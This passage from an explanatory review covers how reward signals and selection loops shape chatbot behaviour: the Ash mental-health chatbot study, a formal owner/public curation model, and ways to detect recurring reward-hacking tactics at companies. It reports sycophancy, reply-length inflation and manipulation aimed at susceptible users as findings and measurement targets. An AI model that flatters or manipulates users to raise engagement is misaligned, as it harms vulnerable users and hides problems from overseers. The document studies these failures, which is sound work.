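In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) studied Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by their company, Slingshot AI. They trained a network to predict 39 user behaviors, such as agreeing, gaining an insight or returning days later. They used weighted sums of these predictions to choose among candidate replies, and tested different weights on simulated users before release.

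Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that a longer-term target may not remove the incentive to flatter. Choosing replies only for user agreement produced 95 percent of the increase in predicted return visits achieved by their final mix of 26 signals. Policies optimised for agreement and similar signals also made users write less, and signs of distress fell, which the researchers attribute to users disclosing less rather than feeling better. The weighting with the highest predicted return rate penalised long user messages, and they rejected it because of the same concern about disclosure.

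They report that a policy trained on the final mix increased retention in a live A/B test. But when they used the same mix as the reward for online reinforcement learning, replies grew from 116 to 253 words without adding much useful content. A mix that is safe for choosing among existing replies can therefore fail under stronger optimisation. The simulation is also only a partial safeguard, since simulated and real users agreed on the direction of change in 86 percent of the comparisons where both showed a significant change.

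### When the owner and the public both select

Developers influence the loop even when nothing needs repair, because they choose which outputs a model learns from. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, model the long-run effect of such choices. They call the developer the owner and the users the public, and give each a fixed reward function. Each round has four steps:

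1. The owner draws K outputs from the current model and picks one, favoring those with a higher owner reward.
2. A new model trains on many such picks.
3. The public picks from the new model's outputs in the same way, for example by upvoting or sharing them.
4. The public's picks join the dataset for later rounds.

The picks follow the Bradley-Terry formula, extended from two options to K. Selection with a reward function r multiplies the share of output x by

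the average of K·e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(y₁) + … + e^r(y_K−1))

where the y's are the other outputs in the draw. With K = 2, suppose that a model produces two kinds of answer equally often and the owner's rewards for them differ by 1. The owner's selection alone raises the better kind's share from 50 to 62 percent in the first round, then to 72 and 82 percent. The effect compounds because each round starts from the previous model, as it did with a moving reference policy in the previous section.

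Falahati and colleagues derive three long-run outcomes:

- **Consensus collapse.** If the owner and public have the same favorite outputs, everything else disappears.
- **Compromise on shared optima.** If their favorites partly overlap, only the outputs that are favorites of both survive.
- **Owner-led refinement.** If they share no favorites, only the owner's survive, and among those the public's choices determine which remain.

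If the public liked flattery best and the owner liked accuracy best, the process would end with the most flattering of the most accurate answers. This result depends on an assumption in the idealised equations that only the owner's selection directly determines what the next model learns. If both selections acted fully in every round and K were large, the remaining outputs would be those with the highest sum of the two rewards, which might not be the favorites of either the public or the owner.

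It is unclear whether the owner's or the public's preference prevailed in an experiment with GPT-2. The owner wanted short texts, the public wanted texts of five or six words, and the average length settled at around four words. The paper gives the owner's preferred range as one to three words in one place and three to four in another. The result matches the owner's preference only if the second range is correct.

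Falahati and colleagues also prove that, when the owner and public have different favorites, no process of this kind can simultaneously keep outputs that only one side favors, give both sides equal influence, and reach the same result from any starting model. The convergence results assume that the original data become a negligible share of the total and that preferences never change, so they don't cover users who tire of flattery or developers who rewrite their rules. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) extends this work to several models that train on each other's outputs, and finds that human selection can then weaken or even reverse long-term alignment.

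### Cycling, convergence or separate repairs?

The company cases look most like a series of separate repairs. Cursor changed two reward rules, Meta adjusted a weight, and OpenAI restored an older model. None of the companies describes an old exploit returning. But each account covers only a few incidents, and every repair changes the payoffs, which the theorems on cycling assume are fixed. Cycling could still occur between repairs without being reported.

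Cursor's loop would be a good place to test whether tactics decline because of repairs, cycle, or converge. A new checkpoint every five hours would mean about 33 rounds a week, compared with one a week in Bai and colleagues' experiment. Cursor has published a chart of Composer's editing rate over time, but it would also need to publish the rates of other tactics at each checkpoint and the dates of all rule changes. If repairs were responsible, a tactic would decline soon after a rule change. If tactics cycled, they would fall and rise again under unchanged rules. If they converged, their rates would level off, possibly above zero.

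Changes in users need to be measured separately from changes in the policy. Complaints could fall because the policy has improved or because users have stopped bothering to complain. To help tell the difference, a company could keep serving one old checkpoint to a small random sample of users. If reactions to that unchanged checkpoint shifted, the cause would have to be the users or their tasks.

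Overall rates can also hide targeting. In Williams and colleagues' case where 2 percent of users are susceptible, a policy that manipulated all of them would use the tactic in only about 2 percent of conversations, so companies would need to compare rates across kinds of users. They would also need to measure outcomes that play no part in the reward, such as the results of security reviews of code that users accepted months earlier. Otherwise, a tactic that users never notice would look the same as one that had disappeared.
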